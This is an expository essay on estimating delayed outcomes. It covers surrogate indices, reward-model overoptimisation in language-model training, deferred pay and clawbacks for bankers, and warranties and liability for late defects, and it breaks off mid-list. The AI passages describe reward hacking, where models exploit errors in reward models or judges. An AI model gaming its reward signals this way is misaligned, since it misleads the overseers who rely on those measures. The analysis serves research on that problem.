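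The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about how fast AI can progress. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it accepts that today's models need far more data than people do, but expects AI researchers working inside a data centre to invent much more efficient ways of learning. It argues that these methods would also work on real jobs, just as one learning method can master both chess and Go even though a program trained on chess cannot play Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time that AI takes to improve its own software. It guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

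Those 300 years of experience would include no results that took longer than four months to appear, though organisations' old records could supply some of these.

Missing feedback may not prevent automation, because people do this work without much feedback either. A pension adviser may retire before most clients do, so an AI system could match the adviser without knowing how the clients' retirements went. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger on how soon AI could replace people in this work, while Reed's is stronger on how soon AI could far outperform them. Neither has measured how much missing feedback slows a model's progress.

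In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This shows a weakness in work that is hard to grade automatically. It doesn't show that delayed consequences cause the weakness, because the reviewers could see the faults as soon as they read the papers.

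A common objection is that AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck, but want researchers and regulators to ask how to speed them up, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Better organisation could remove some of the delay, but a trial of whether a drug prevents strokes has to continue until enough patients have had strokes, unless the researchers can rely on an earlier measurement.

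## Early indicators as substitutes for waiting

People who cannot wait for a late outcome can measure something sooner and use it to predict the outcome. Doctors and statisticians call such an *early indicator* a surrogate. Unlike the simulated outcomes that raters saw in the shop experiment, an early indicator is a real measurement. But the prediction based on it can still be badly wrong, as it was when heart drugs suppressed premature beats but increased deaths.

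### Prentice's criterion

An indicator can correlate strongly with an outcome, as premature beats did with sudden death, and still be a poor substitute for it. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test of whether a treatment affects the indicator must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, researchers look for this condition:

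P(outcome | indicator, treatment) = P(outcome | indicator)

Once a patient's early indicator is known, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the later outcome. If two drugs bring similar patients to the same blood pressure, the same proportion of each group should have strokes. If the proportion is higher in one group, the drugs differ in some effect on stroke risk that the blood pressure readings don't capture.

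Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify and match the original definition only for outcomes with two possible values, such as alive or dead. Checking the conditions also requires late outcomes under each treatment, so someone must wait for those outcomes at least once.

### The surrogate index

A single indicator often misses part of an effect. A school programme might raise later earnings by improving mathematics, language and social skills, but a mathematics test would measure only the first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. It uses data from a new experiment whose late outcomes are not yet known, and older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. The older records need not show who received any treatment.

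1. In the old records, estimate how the early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to each person in the new experiment. The result is the person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average index from the treatment group's.

If the prediction is a weighted sum, the estimated effect is

Σ (weight of measure j) × (effect of the treatment on measure j)

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In old records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The method predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 percentage points (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1).

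Even with random assignment in the new experiment, the prediction depends on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. *Comparability* means that people with the same early measures have the same average outcome in both sets of data. The data cannot confirm either assumption, because they contain nobody whose treatment and late outcome are both known.

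### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and followed them for 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues treated the 5,445 participants in Riverside as the new experiment and hid their late outcomes. The old records came from 13,725 people in three other places. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments.

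In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of estimating this effect from early data.

| Quarters of data used | Effect so far, taken as the long-term effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded, so anyone who assumed that its effect in the first six quarters would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%. The index was nearly right after 18 months. It also predicted a $239 gain in quarterly earnings, and the true gain was $249.

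The result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 30% of the total effect. Athey and colleagues also already knew the actual nine-year result, so they could tell that six quarters were enough and three were not.

Restoring the hidden outcomes made it possible to check the assumptions. At six quarters, the surrogacy assumption passed, since people with similar early records later worked about equally often in the treatment and control groups. The comparability assumption failed, because the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with similar early records. A gap like this cancels out if it is the same in both groups, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without the surrogacy assumption, the early data were consistent with any effect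 on employment from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a new job-training programme could use an index that had already worked for several earlier programmes.

### Recommending new podcasts

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later, but a show released last week has no two-month record. Spotify's earlier system learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days before, and gave newer shows a default score. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, built a model that learns from older shows how listening on each of the 60 days relates to listening on the others. It then updates its estimate for a new show as each day's data arrive.

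In a two-month randomised test of hundreds of millions of users, each recommendation of a recent show led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days than it did under the old system. Across all shows, the increase was over 10%. People tried slightly fewer of the podcasts they were shown, however, so a company that counted only first plays would have preferred the old system.

In simulations, a version of the model that learned only from whether people came back on the second day did poorly, while the full model did almost as well as one that had all 60 days of data immediately. But without what it had learned from older shows, the model did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. The early data were useful because the model could interpret them using other listeners' complete records.

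As in Riverside, the early data are the first part of the outcome itself. A career change or a school curriculum may not produce early data of this kind. Sixty days of listening is also only an indicator of whether people are glad they found the podcast.

### How an index gets the sign wrong

Suppose a treatment raises an indicator by 1, and each unit of the indicator adds 0.5 to the outcome. The treatment also lowers the outcome by 0.8 through effects that do not pass through the indicator.

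predicted effect = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

true effect = 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

The index predicts a gain when the treatment actually causes a loss, even though the estimate of 0.5 per unit is exactly right. Testing more people would make the prediction more precise but would not correct it. Measuring a second indicator, on the separate path, would. If the treatment lowers that indicator by 1, and each unit of it is worth 0.8, the index becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

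An index can mislead even when the indicator carries the whole effect, if something unmeasured influences both the indicator and the outcome (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). A simple formula in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (Chen, 2026) can be illustrated with an app. People with more free time use the app more, both now and next year. In old records, each extra hour of use now goes with two extra hours next year, one caused by the early use and one by the free time. A new feature that adds an hour now will add only one hour next year, because it gives nobody more free time, but the index predicts two.

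Online platforms have the most experience of how often early results point the wrong way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought that effects seldom change sign. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions mostly involve quality. When Facebook switched off ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. But platforms usually stop experiments that start badly, so they have less evidence on how often a bad start leads to a good result.

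A surrogate index can get the sign of an effect right and still lead to wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared two-week predictions with two-month results in 200 tests at Netflix. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% showed a significant benefit at two months. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes that showed such a benefit. Some of the disagreements must come from noise in the two-month results. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 95% agreement rate for launch decisions at Netflix, but a rule of never launching anything would also have agreed most of the time, because most changes there had no significant effect.

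### Optimising an indicator

Rewarding a learner for raising an indicator is a much harder test of the indicator than measuring it in one experiment. The learner tries many actions and keeps whichever raise the indicator most, including any that do so without improving the outcome.

Suppose 99 of 100 possible actions raise the indicator by no more than 1, and each unit of the indicator adds 0.5 to the outcome. The hundredth action, a misleading headline, raises the indicator by 3 but also has a separate effect that lowers the outcome by 2. Anyone who tested an action at random would probably conclude that the indicator predicts the outcome well. A learner that maximises the indicator will choose the headline, which lowers the outcome by 0.5 when the predicted effect was a gain of 1.5.

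People can do the same thing deliberately. One expert at the workshop described teams that notice 7-day engagement predicts 60-day engagement, and then start sending users a notification every seventh day.

Ordinary noise does less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the indicator equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

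variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If an early indicator's error has the same variance as the true outcome, half the gain in the indicator is real, and stronger optimisation keeps improving the true outcome. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that when very large errors are common enough relative to very large true gains, strong optimisation becomes useless or even harmful.

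Gao and colleagues measured the harm with one large reward model standing in for human judges. Smaller reward models learned to imitate its choices. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and a small reward model picked its favourite. As n increased, the large model's score for the chosen answers followed

score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until d = α/2β, then falls, and is back where it started at d = α/β. The small model's own score kept rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same pattern in training methods that use no reward model.

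Gao and colleagues could see where the true score peaked because their substitute judge produced scores immediately. If the true outcome takes two years to appear, a developer will see only the rising indicator and will not know when to stop optimizing for it.

### Adding indicators

Adding indicators helps if they measure effects that the existing ones miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long these people stay on the seller's website would reveal much of the problem.

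*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, at one business, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the real effect on 18-month revenue from the second month onward. Choosing which customers to target by their early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. But the experts at the workshop said that elaborate indices often do no better than the early value of the metric of interest. Combining indicators also helps little if none of them is informative, as with the code metrics that failed to predict later trouble.

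In AI training, developers can average the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, found that this made it harder for a language model to exploit errors in the reward, but did not prevent it, because the reward models made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. If k reward models share an error b, and each also has an independent error with variance σ², averaging reduces the variance of the independent error to σ²/k but leaves b unchanged. Reward models trained on the same immediate ratings are likely to share the raters' mistakes about late consequences, so averaging more of them is unlikely to remove those mistakes.

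### Updating the index as outcomes arrive

A developer can also keep re-estimating how an indicator relates to the outcome. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new preferences on a language model's latest answers in each of four rounds and retrained the reward model. Overoptimisation decreased, most when they kept the data from every round. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small, and a larger reward model supplied the preferences immediately, whereas four rounds would take eight years if each outcome took two years to appear.

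Within a single experiment, some people's outcomes usually arrive before others'. Chen studies estimates that use these to correct the index. In the simplest form,

effect = predicted effect for everyone + (actual effect − predicted effect, among people whose outcomes are known)

In the example with the separate path, this gives 0.5 + (−0.3 − 0.5) = −0.3, which is correct.

Chen tested both approaches on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding some of the outcomes at random. The uncorrected index was wrong by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for this kind of error detected a problem in 11% of trials. Chen therefore recommends using the corrected estimate from the start instead of relying on the index until a check fails. The correction gives less precise estimates than a valid index would, and it assumes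 that the people whose outcomes are known resemble the rest. It also works poorly when outcomes are rare. In one such test, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 85% of the time.

### Holding outcomes back for an audit

An audit compares the index with true outcomes for the model or treatment now in use. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap AI judge to score five systems' answers to 4,961 prompts. GPT-5 also scored a small sample of one system's answers. They used this sample to learn how to predict GPT-5's score from the cheap judge's, then checked a sample of answers from each of the other four systems to see whether the average prediction error was zero. The predictions passed this test for three systems, but for the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, they were too high by 0.31 on average.

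That system was probably easier to catch than one that had learned to exploit the judge. GPT-5's scores were also immediate evaluations, so the experiment supports the auditing method but doesn't show how well it works on late outcomes. The best support for using it on late outcomes is the platforms' experience. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without some long-running experiments, and that even a few are very valuable.

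The audited outcomes must not be used to fit the index or choose the model, since a model chosen for doing well on them will look better than it is. An audit also takes as long as the outcome takes to appear, so several generations of models may have trained on a bad indicator before anyone can use an audit to rule it out.

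## Deferred pay and clawbacks

Most employers pay for work long before they know its delayed results. A bank cannot see how carefully a loan officer checked a borrower, but it learns something from whether the borrower repays. It can therefore use *deferred pay*, promising a bonus now and paying it in a few years if the loan is still sound. Bankers call the cancellation of a deferred bonus before payment *malus*. In a *clawback*, the bank takes back a bonus it has already paid because later evidence is bad.

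### Choosing the payment date

Inderst and Opp work out how long an employer should wait before paying a bonus. In their model, a worker chooses once between careful and careless work, and careful work takes more effort. The employer wants careful work as cheaply as possible, cannot fine the worker, and can make the bonus depend on anything that has happened by the payment date. Waiting improves the evidence but also costs the employer money, because the worker discounts the future more steeply than the employer does, so a later bonus has to be larger to be worth the same to the worker.

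Suppose the worker is risk-neutral, meaning that only average pay matters to them, and has poor alternatives elsewhere. The employer then does best to pay on a single date, and only if the record is the one that most favours care. For a loan officer, that is a record without defaults, though where early signs are inverted, the best record can begin with a failure. The strength of the evidence at time t is

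I(t) = 1 − P(record after careless work) / P(record after careful work)

Suppose careless loans fail at a yearly rate higher by k. After t years, a careless loan is exp(−kt) times as likely as a careful one to have survived, so I(t) = 1 − exp(−kt). Let C be the cost of care to the officer, and B the value of the bonus to the officer today, allowing for the chance of losing it. Carelessness reduces that value by B × I(t), so the officer will take care only if B × I(t) is at least C. If the officer's discount rate exceeds the bank's by d, the cheapest sufficient bonus costs the bank

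C × exp(dt) / (1 − exp(−kt))

This is lowest when exp(−dt)(1 − exp(−kt)) is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k × exp(−kt) = d × (1 − exp(−kt))

t = (1/k) ln(1 + k/d)

For k = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the best date is after about 6.5 years. If the officer is more impatient, with d = 0.10, the best date is after about 4.6 years. The table shows the cost of other dates in the first case, assuming care costs the officer $1,000.

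| Payment date | Value of the bonus to the officer | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3,860 | $4,060 |
| 3 years | $1,690 | $1,960 |
| 4 years | $1,430 | $1,750 |
| 6.5 years | $1,170 | $1,610 |
| 10 years | $1,050 | $1,740 |
| 15 years | $1,010 | $2,140 |

After one year the bank has learned so little that it must offer nearly four times what care costs the officer. The exact date matters much less once the bank waits a few years, since any date between four and ten years keeps the cost within 9% of the lowest possible.

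With this kind of evidence, the best date is never later than 1/d, or 20 years when d is 0.05, however slowly the evidence of careless lending appears. Beyond that point, waiting longer always adds more cost through impatience than the extra evidence saves. But if there is an arrival delay, so that no loan can fail in its first ten years, the best date is exactly ten years later and the cost of obtaining care rises by 65%. Deferred pay therefore suits a business loan much better than a thirty-year pension plan.

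### Outside offers and risk aversion

The bank should pay an officer sooner if the officer has a better offer elsewhere. Suppose keeping the officer takes a package worth $2,000 instead of $1,170. With more to lose, the officer will take care even if the evidence is weaker, so the bank can pay once I(t) reaches one half, after 2.3 years. When evidence arrives in bursts, the cheapest contract may have two payment dates, an early one mainly to match the outside offer and a late one to use late evidence.

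Most people are also risk-averse and would dislike a bonus that depends entirely on one date. Inderst and Opp show that the employer should then spread payments over several dates and reward good records as well as perfect ones. The standard rises over time, so the same payment requires a better record in year eight than in year four. Private equity funds often apply this kind of rule, with managers sharing in the profits only after investors have received a minimum return that grows each year.

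The theory may help explain why some executives wait longer than others for their pay. Economists measure this wait by the pay package's *duration*, the average wait for each part of it, weighted by value. Inderst and Opp cite a 2014 finding by Gopalan and colleagues that executive pay has a longer duration in companies that spend heavily on research. Such companies may learn little about an executive's decisions at first and much more later, for instance when a patent office accepts or rejects an application.

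That finding fits the model but is not a strong test of it. In the model, faster growth in the evidence lengthens the best wait for executives with poor alternatives and shortens it for those with good ones, so the opposite finding could also have fit. Research-intensive companies may also be short of cash, which would be a reason to pay in shares that executives receive later.

### The rules for bankers and executives

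Governments began to regulate the timing of bankers' pay after the 2007–08 financial crisis, because they believed that quick bonuses had encouraged bankers to take risks that led to losses years later. The British rules apply to "material risk takers", meaning staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's safety. From 2016, the most senior of them had to wait up to seven years for the deferred part of a bonus.

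In October 2025, Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), reduced the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered. Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. They can also start paying senior managers the deferred part gradually from the time of the award, instead of from the third year.

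These changes shorten the wait by more than you would expect from the headline figures. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus previously had £600,000 deferred and now has £468,000 deferred. If the bank pays the deferred part in equal yearly instalments as early as the rules allow, the average wait for the whole bonus falls from three years to about 1.2 years.

The PRA based the four-year minimum partly on its analysis of how long bad outcomes take to emerge. About 70% emerged within four years of the decision, but less than half emerged within three. After three years, a bank may already have paid out three quarters of the deferred money. Such a count cannot include undiscovered failures, so the true share that emerges within four years may be lower.

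Clawback is meant to cover some of the later cases. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, describe a seven-year clawback period under the 2016 rules, which banks could extend to ten years for senior managers in certain circumstances. The PRA cites "enhanced clawback periods" as one reason senior managers will remain accountable despite the shorter deferral. It also expects banks to freeze deferred awards while they investigate someone, and to consider reducing the pay of managers above that person.

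American stock exchanges have a narrower rule for all kinds of listed companies, under a regulation that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022. If a company has to correct its published accounts, it must recover the excess incentive pay that its executives received over the previous three financial years. For example, if an executive's bonus was 10% of profit and the company reduces its reported profit from $50 million to $40 million, the executive must return $1 million, even if they had nothing to do with the error.

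This rule corrects a faulty early measurement, but it does not make pay depend on how decisions turn out. An executive who overpays for a rival keeps the bonus even if the merger fails six years later, as long as the accounts were right at the time.

The American bank Wells Fargo recovered executives' pay before that rule existed. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up $41 million in share awards he had not yet received, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, gave up $19 million. In April 2017 the board took back $28 million it had already paid Stumpf and cancelled $47 million of Tolstedt's share options.

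Only about a fifth of this $135 million was money the bank had already paid out. The rest was awards and options that it could cancel, which is much easier than recovering money from someone who may have spent it or may go to court to keep it. The board's investigation traced the misconduct back to at least 2002, so the bank left many years of earlier bonuses untouched.

### Effects on risk-taking

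The best evidence that pay rules reduced risk in banking comes from comparing banks with other companies. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) studies the pay code that Britain introduced in 2010, which included deferral. Afterwards, both banks and other British companies contributed more to systemic risk, the danger that a failure will spread through the financial system, but the increase was smaller for banks. Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* reports that the British and European pay rules generally reduced risky investing, as measured by volatility and borrowing.

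The 2010 code also required banks to pay part of each bonus in shares, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of deferral. Governments were also making banks hold more capital in those years, which could have reduced risk on its own. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), no empirical evidence shows that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. However, a rule can reduce risk without being necessary or sufficient to curb it.

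Other evidence on deferral is mixed. Sakalauskaite and Harris cite a laboratory experiment in which the threat of losing a deferred bonus could curb excessive risk-taking. But when Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan simulated the rules' effect on banks in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers’ Risk-Taking*, deferral made no material difference, while capping bonuses could reduce risk substantially.

In an experiment described in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid experienced loan officers in India to assess real loan applications and collected 14,675 decisions. Bonuses for good loans combined with penalties for defaults made the officers screen applications more carefully and choose more profitable loans. When the officers had to wait three months for the money, measures of their screening effort fell by 5% to 14%, and the quality of their loans fell by less.

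The applications in this experiment came from old files, so the researchers already knew how the loans had turned out and learned nothing more by delaying pay. The experiment therefore measures only how much delay weakens the incentive, and the effect seems to have been large. If effort falls in proportion to the value of the bonus, the officers were discounting later pay by roughly 20% to 60% a year. With d in that range, the best payment date in the earlier example would be only 1.4 to 3 years after the loan. The officers may also have doubted that they would be paid, and an established employer could reduce that doubt.

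Delaying pay did some good when the bonus was badly designed. Loan officers who received a bonus for each loan they approved made more loans of lower quality, and delaying the bonus by three months reduced this harm. These officers also gave applications better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' actual quality. A bank that judged its lending by those ratings could have concluded that the worse loans were safer.

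### What banks do in response

Employees who must wait longer for their bonuses may want more pay in return. Sakalauskaite and Harris tested this with the 2016 reform, which lengthened deferral for some senior staff at large British banks but not for their colleagues. Total pay rose about 3% more for the affected staff. They estimated that when half of a bonus is deferred, extending the deferral from three years to seven costs the employee about 1.75% of the bonus, so the delay alone does not explain the increase. Affected staff may also have wanted compensation for the greater risk of losing the money.

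The pattern does not fit this explanation perfectly. The increase was clear among people whose minimum wait rose to five years but not among those whose wait rose to seven, even though the longer wait gave them more to be compensated for. Sakalauskaite and Harris had capped extreme pay figures, which may have hidden a change among the highest earners. Without the cap, the result for the seven-year group became statistically significant.

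Banks also deferred a smaller share of bonuses. Some had been deferring more than the rules required, and for the affected staff this extra share nearly halved. Among people with the new seven-year wait, the average share deferred fell from 70% to 64%. Sakalauskaite and Harris leave open whether the benefits to financial stability outweighed these effects.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) argues that strict rules can make bankers less careful, although regulators often assume that keeping bonuses at risk for longer makes them more prudent. Shareholders set the pay, and they may want more risk than is good for society if they expect the government to rescue the bank. A deferral rule changes only what it costs shareholders to obtain different levels of care, so they still have that motive.

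The figures in the earlier table show how this can backfire. Suppose careful lending is worth $1,900 to the shareholders. If they can choose the payment date, they will spend $1,610 on a bonus that makes the officer careful. If a regulator makes them wait 15 years, the same care costs $2,140, so they would do better to pay a flat salary and accept careless lending. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a strict enough deferral rule always has this effect, because more care requires a larger bonus and larger bonuses cost more to defer.

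A moderate minimum deferral period increases care more reliably when bankers have good offers elsewhere. Competition then fixes the total value of their pay, so a bank can obtain more care only by paying later. Suppose a bank plans to pay after three years but would need to wait five to obtain a higher standard of care. A four-year minimum makes the lower standard more expensive without affecting the five-year plan, so the extra cost of the higher standard falls.

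Hoffmann and colleagues find that requiring clawbacks on top of deferral adds little. Shareholders who have to delay a bonus will already make it depend on everything they learn in the meantime, and they can replace some of the bonus with salary, which the rules do not cover. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend starting with higher capital requirements instead, because shareholders with more of their own money at stake have a reason to pay for care without a bonus rule. Where regulators cannot raise them far enough, moderate deferral may still be useful for staff with good outside offers.

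The effect of mandatory deferral also depends on the job. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) considers jobs that involve both winning business and being careful about it, such as mortgage broking. If the employer previously paid a commission just for closing the deal, mandatory deferral makes brokers more careful, because an employer that has to delay the commission may as well make it depend on how the mortgage turns out. If brokers need little encouragement to win business, deferral can make them less careful.

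### Bad luck and early departures

People can also lose deferred pay through bad luck. If careful loans fail at a rate of 2% a year, a careful officer in the example has a 12% chance of losing the bonus before it is due at 6.5 years. The bank can compensate a risk-neutral officer by making the bonus about 14% larger, but a risk-averse one would want more. In a recession, many careful officers would lose their bonuses at once. Comparing each officer with others who were lending at the same time would remove some of this shared luck.

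British banks asked the PRA how they should adjust pay when market volatility or political events had contributed to a loss. The PRA declined to give further guidance, saying that banks' businesses differ too much. Each bank therefore has to judge for itself how much of a bad result was the employee's fault, often years after the employee's decision.

People also change jobs before the results of their work are known. Kleymenova and Tuna found that after the 2010 code, more chief executives left British banks without being forced out than left other British companies. A banker who would lose deferred pay by leaving can ask the new employer to replace it. If the replacement does not depend on how the old loans perform, the banker no longer has a financial reason to care about them. British rules therefore require larger banks to ensure that replacement awards can be reduced for misconduct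 in the previous job.

Keeping a loan officer's deferred pay at risk after the officer leaves does not fully solve the problem, because somebody else now manages the loans. A successor who fails to chase late payments can make careful lending look careless, and one who rescues struggling borrowers can hide careless lending. The bank could assess the loans on the day the officer leaves, but it would then be judging them without waiting to see whether they are repaid.

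## Warranties and liability for late defects

An employer can defer a loan officer's bonus, but someone who buys a roof or software has usually paid in full by the time it fails. The buyer can instead ask for a warranty, a promise that the maker will pay for repairs if the product fails within a stated time.

A warranty makes the maker pay for late defects, which gives the maker a reason to avoid them. Buyers can also use a warranty to judge quality on the day of purchase, because offering one costs more for a maker whose products often fail.

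### What the promise reveals

Suppose a good maker's products fail 5% of the time, a bad maker's fail 25% of the time, and a repair costs $1,000. A warranty that covers repairs then costs the good maker $50 per product on average and the bad maker $250. If buyers will pay $100 more for a product with the warranty, the good maker gains $50 by offering it and the bad maker would lose $150. Only the good maker offers it, so buyers who know nothing else about the products can still tell which maker's is better.

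The economist Michael Spence published a model of this kind in 1977. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) notes that the model requires many competing sellers, and buyers who already know how warranties relate to quality. Buyers of a new product seldom know this, and often only one firm sells the product.

Grossman shows that a single seller may still be unable to mislead buyers. Suppose a seller who can be vague but cannot lie labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Warranties can work in a similar way. It is hard to check how well a car was built, even years later, but anybody can see whether it breaks down. Buyers dislike risk, so a full warranty at a suitable price is the best deal for both sides. In Grossman's model, a seller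 who offers less can gain only at the buyer's expense, so buyers take a partial warranty as a sign of low quality.

### Where the signal fails

Most real warranties are partial, often for good reasons. Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality, but it also depends on how buyers treat the product. If owners with a warranty stop servicing the product, and this adds 15 percentage points to both failure rates, the warranty costs one maker $200 and the other $400, and neither will offer it for $100. Makers therefore require servicing, exclude misuse or pay only part of the bill. A buyer then can't tell whether a maker set these limits to guard against careless owners or to hide a weak product.

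The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found evidence of this problem in American small aircraft. A 1994 law exempted manufacturers from most lawsuits once an aircraft was 18 years old, and accidents became less likely after that age. The manufacturers had built these aircraft long before, so the most likely explanation is that owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue. The result does not show whether the threat of lawsuits had made manufacturers design safer aircraft.

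Some buyers also never claim. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, points out that models like Spence's assume everyone does. If only 30% of buyers with a failed product claim, the promise costs the bad maker $75, and offering it for $100 becomes profitable. Other claims fail because nobody can trace the defect to its source, as when several teams have edited a program and each can blame the others. A claim can also fail because the maker closed before the defect appeared.

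Each of these problems lowers s, the chance that a failure leads to payment, and their effects multiply. The promise costs the good maker $50 × s and the bad maker $250 × s. If 80% of makers survive, 70% of buyers claim and 70% of claims succeed, s is about 39% and the promise costs the bad maker $98, just under the $100 the maker earns by offering it.

Lowering the price of the warranty below 250s would deter the bad maker again, but good products usually cost more to make. The good maker spends 50s of the price on repairs, which leaves less than 200s for better materials and labour. The table assumes that a tenth of makers close each year and that every claim against a surviving maker succeeds.

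| When the defect appears | Chance the maker survives | Cost to good maker | Cost to bad maker | Most left for better work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | $50 | $250 | $200 |
| After 5 years | 59% | $30 | $148 | $118 |
| After 10 years | 35% | $17 | $87 | $70 |
| After 20 years | 12% | $6 | $30 | $24 |

Better work saves an average of $200 in repairs, however late the defect appears. But if better work costs an extra $100 and the defect takes ten years to appear, the warranty cannot cover that extra cost. The warranty stops being a reliable signal of quality at even shorter delays if bad makers are also more likely to go out of business.

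### Laws for slow defects

French law requires insurance to protect clients if a builder goes out of business. For ten years after a client accepts a building, the builder is liable for damage that threatens its solidity or makes it unfit for use, and the client doesn't have to prove fault. Builders must insure this liability. Under a 1978 law, the client must also take out a separate policy, which pays for repairs before the insurers settle who was responsible. The client can therefore have the repairs paid for without tracing the defect, even if the builder is no longer in business.

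Because every builder has to make the same promise, the promise no longer distinguishes good builders from bad ones. Insurers can partly make up for this by charging more to builders with bad records, but a new firm has no record. Cover also depends on the insurer staying in business. Gable, a Liechtenstein insurer that covered French building work, failed in 2016, and the Danish insurer Alpha failed in 2018. It is hard to say how much the system has improved French building, since there is no comparable group of French builders without it.

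Clients in many countries also hold back part of the price, known as *retention*. In Britain they typically hold back 3% to 5%, releasing half on completion and the rest about a year later. Retention gives a builder a reason to return and fix a sticking door, but the client has released it long before a roof leaks in its sixth year. It also exposes builders to the client's bankruptcy. When the contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, its subcontractors lost retention money it held.

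Most legal systems limit how long people have to sue, partly because records and memories deteriorate. Suppose a kind of defect appears at random, after ten years on average. About 10% of cases would appear within a one-year retention period, 45% within a six-year limit, 63% within a ten-year limit and 95% within a thirty-year limit. The Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017 led to the discovery of dangerous cladding on many other buildings. Parliament then extended the limit for claims over unfit homes from six years to thirty for work already finished, and to fifteen for later work. Builders and their insurers had priced the older work assuming that their liability would end much sooner.

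### The European rules for software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends product liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Several provisions address the weaknesses of warranties. Product Law Perspective (2026) warns that limits on liability in consumer terms will not protect companies. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A maker can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, unless a software update under its control caused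 the defect, or the lack of an update needed for safety did.

The directive sets three time limits:

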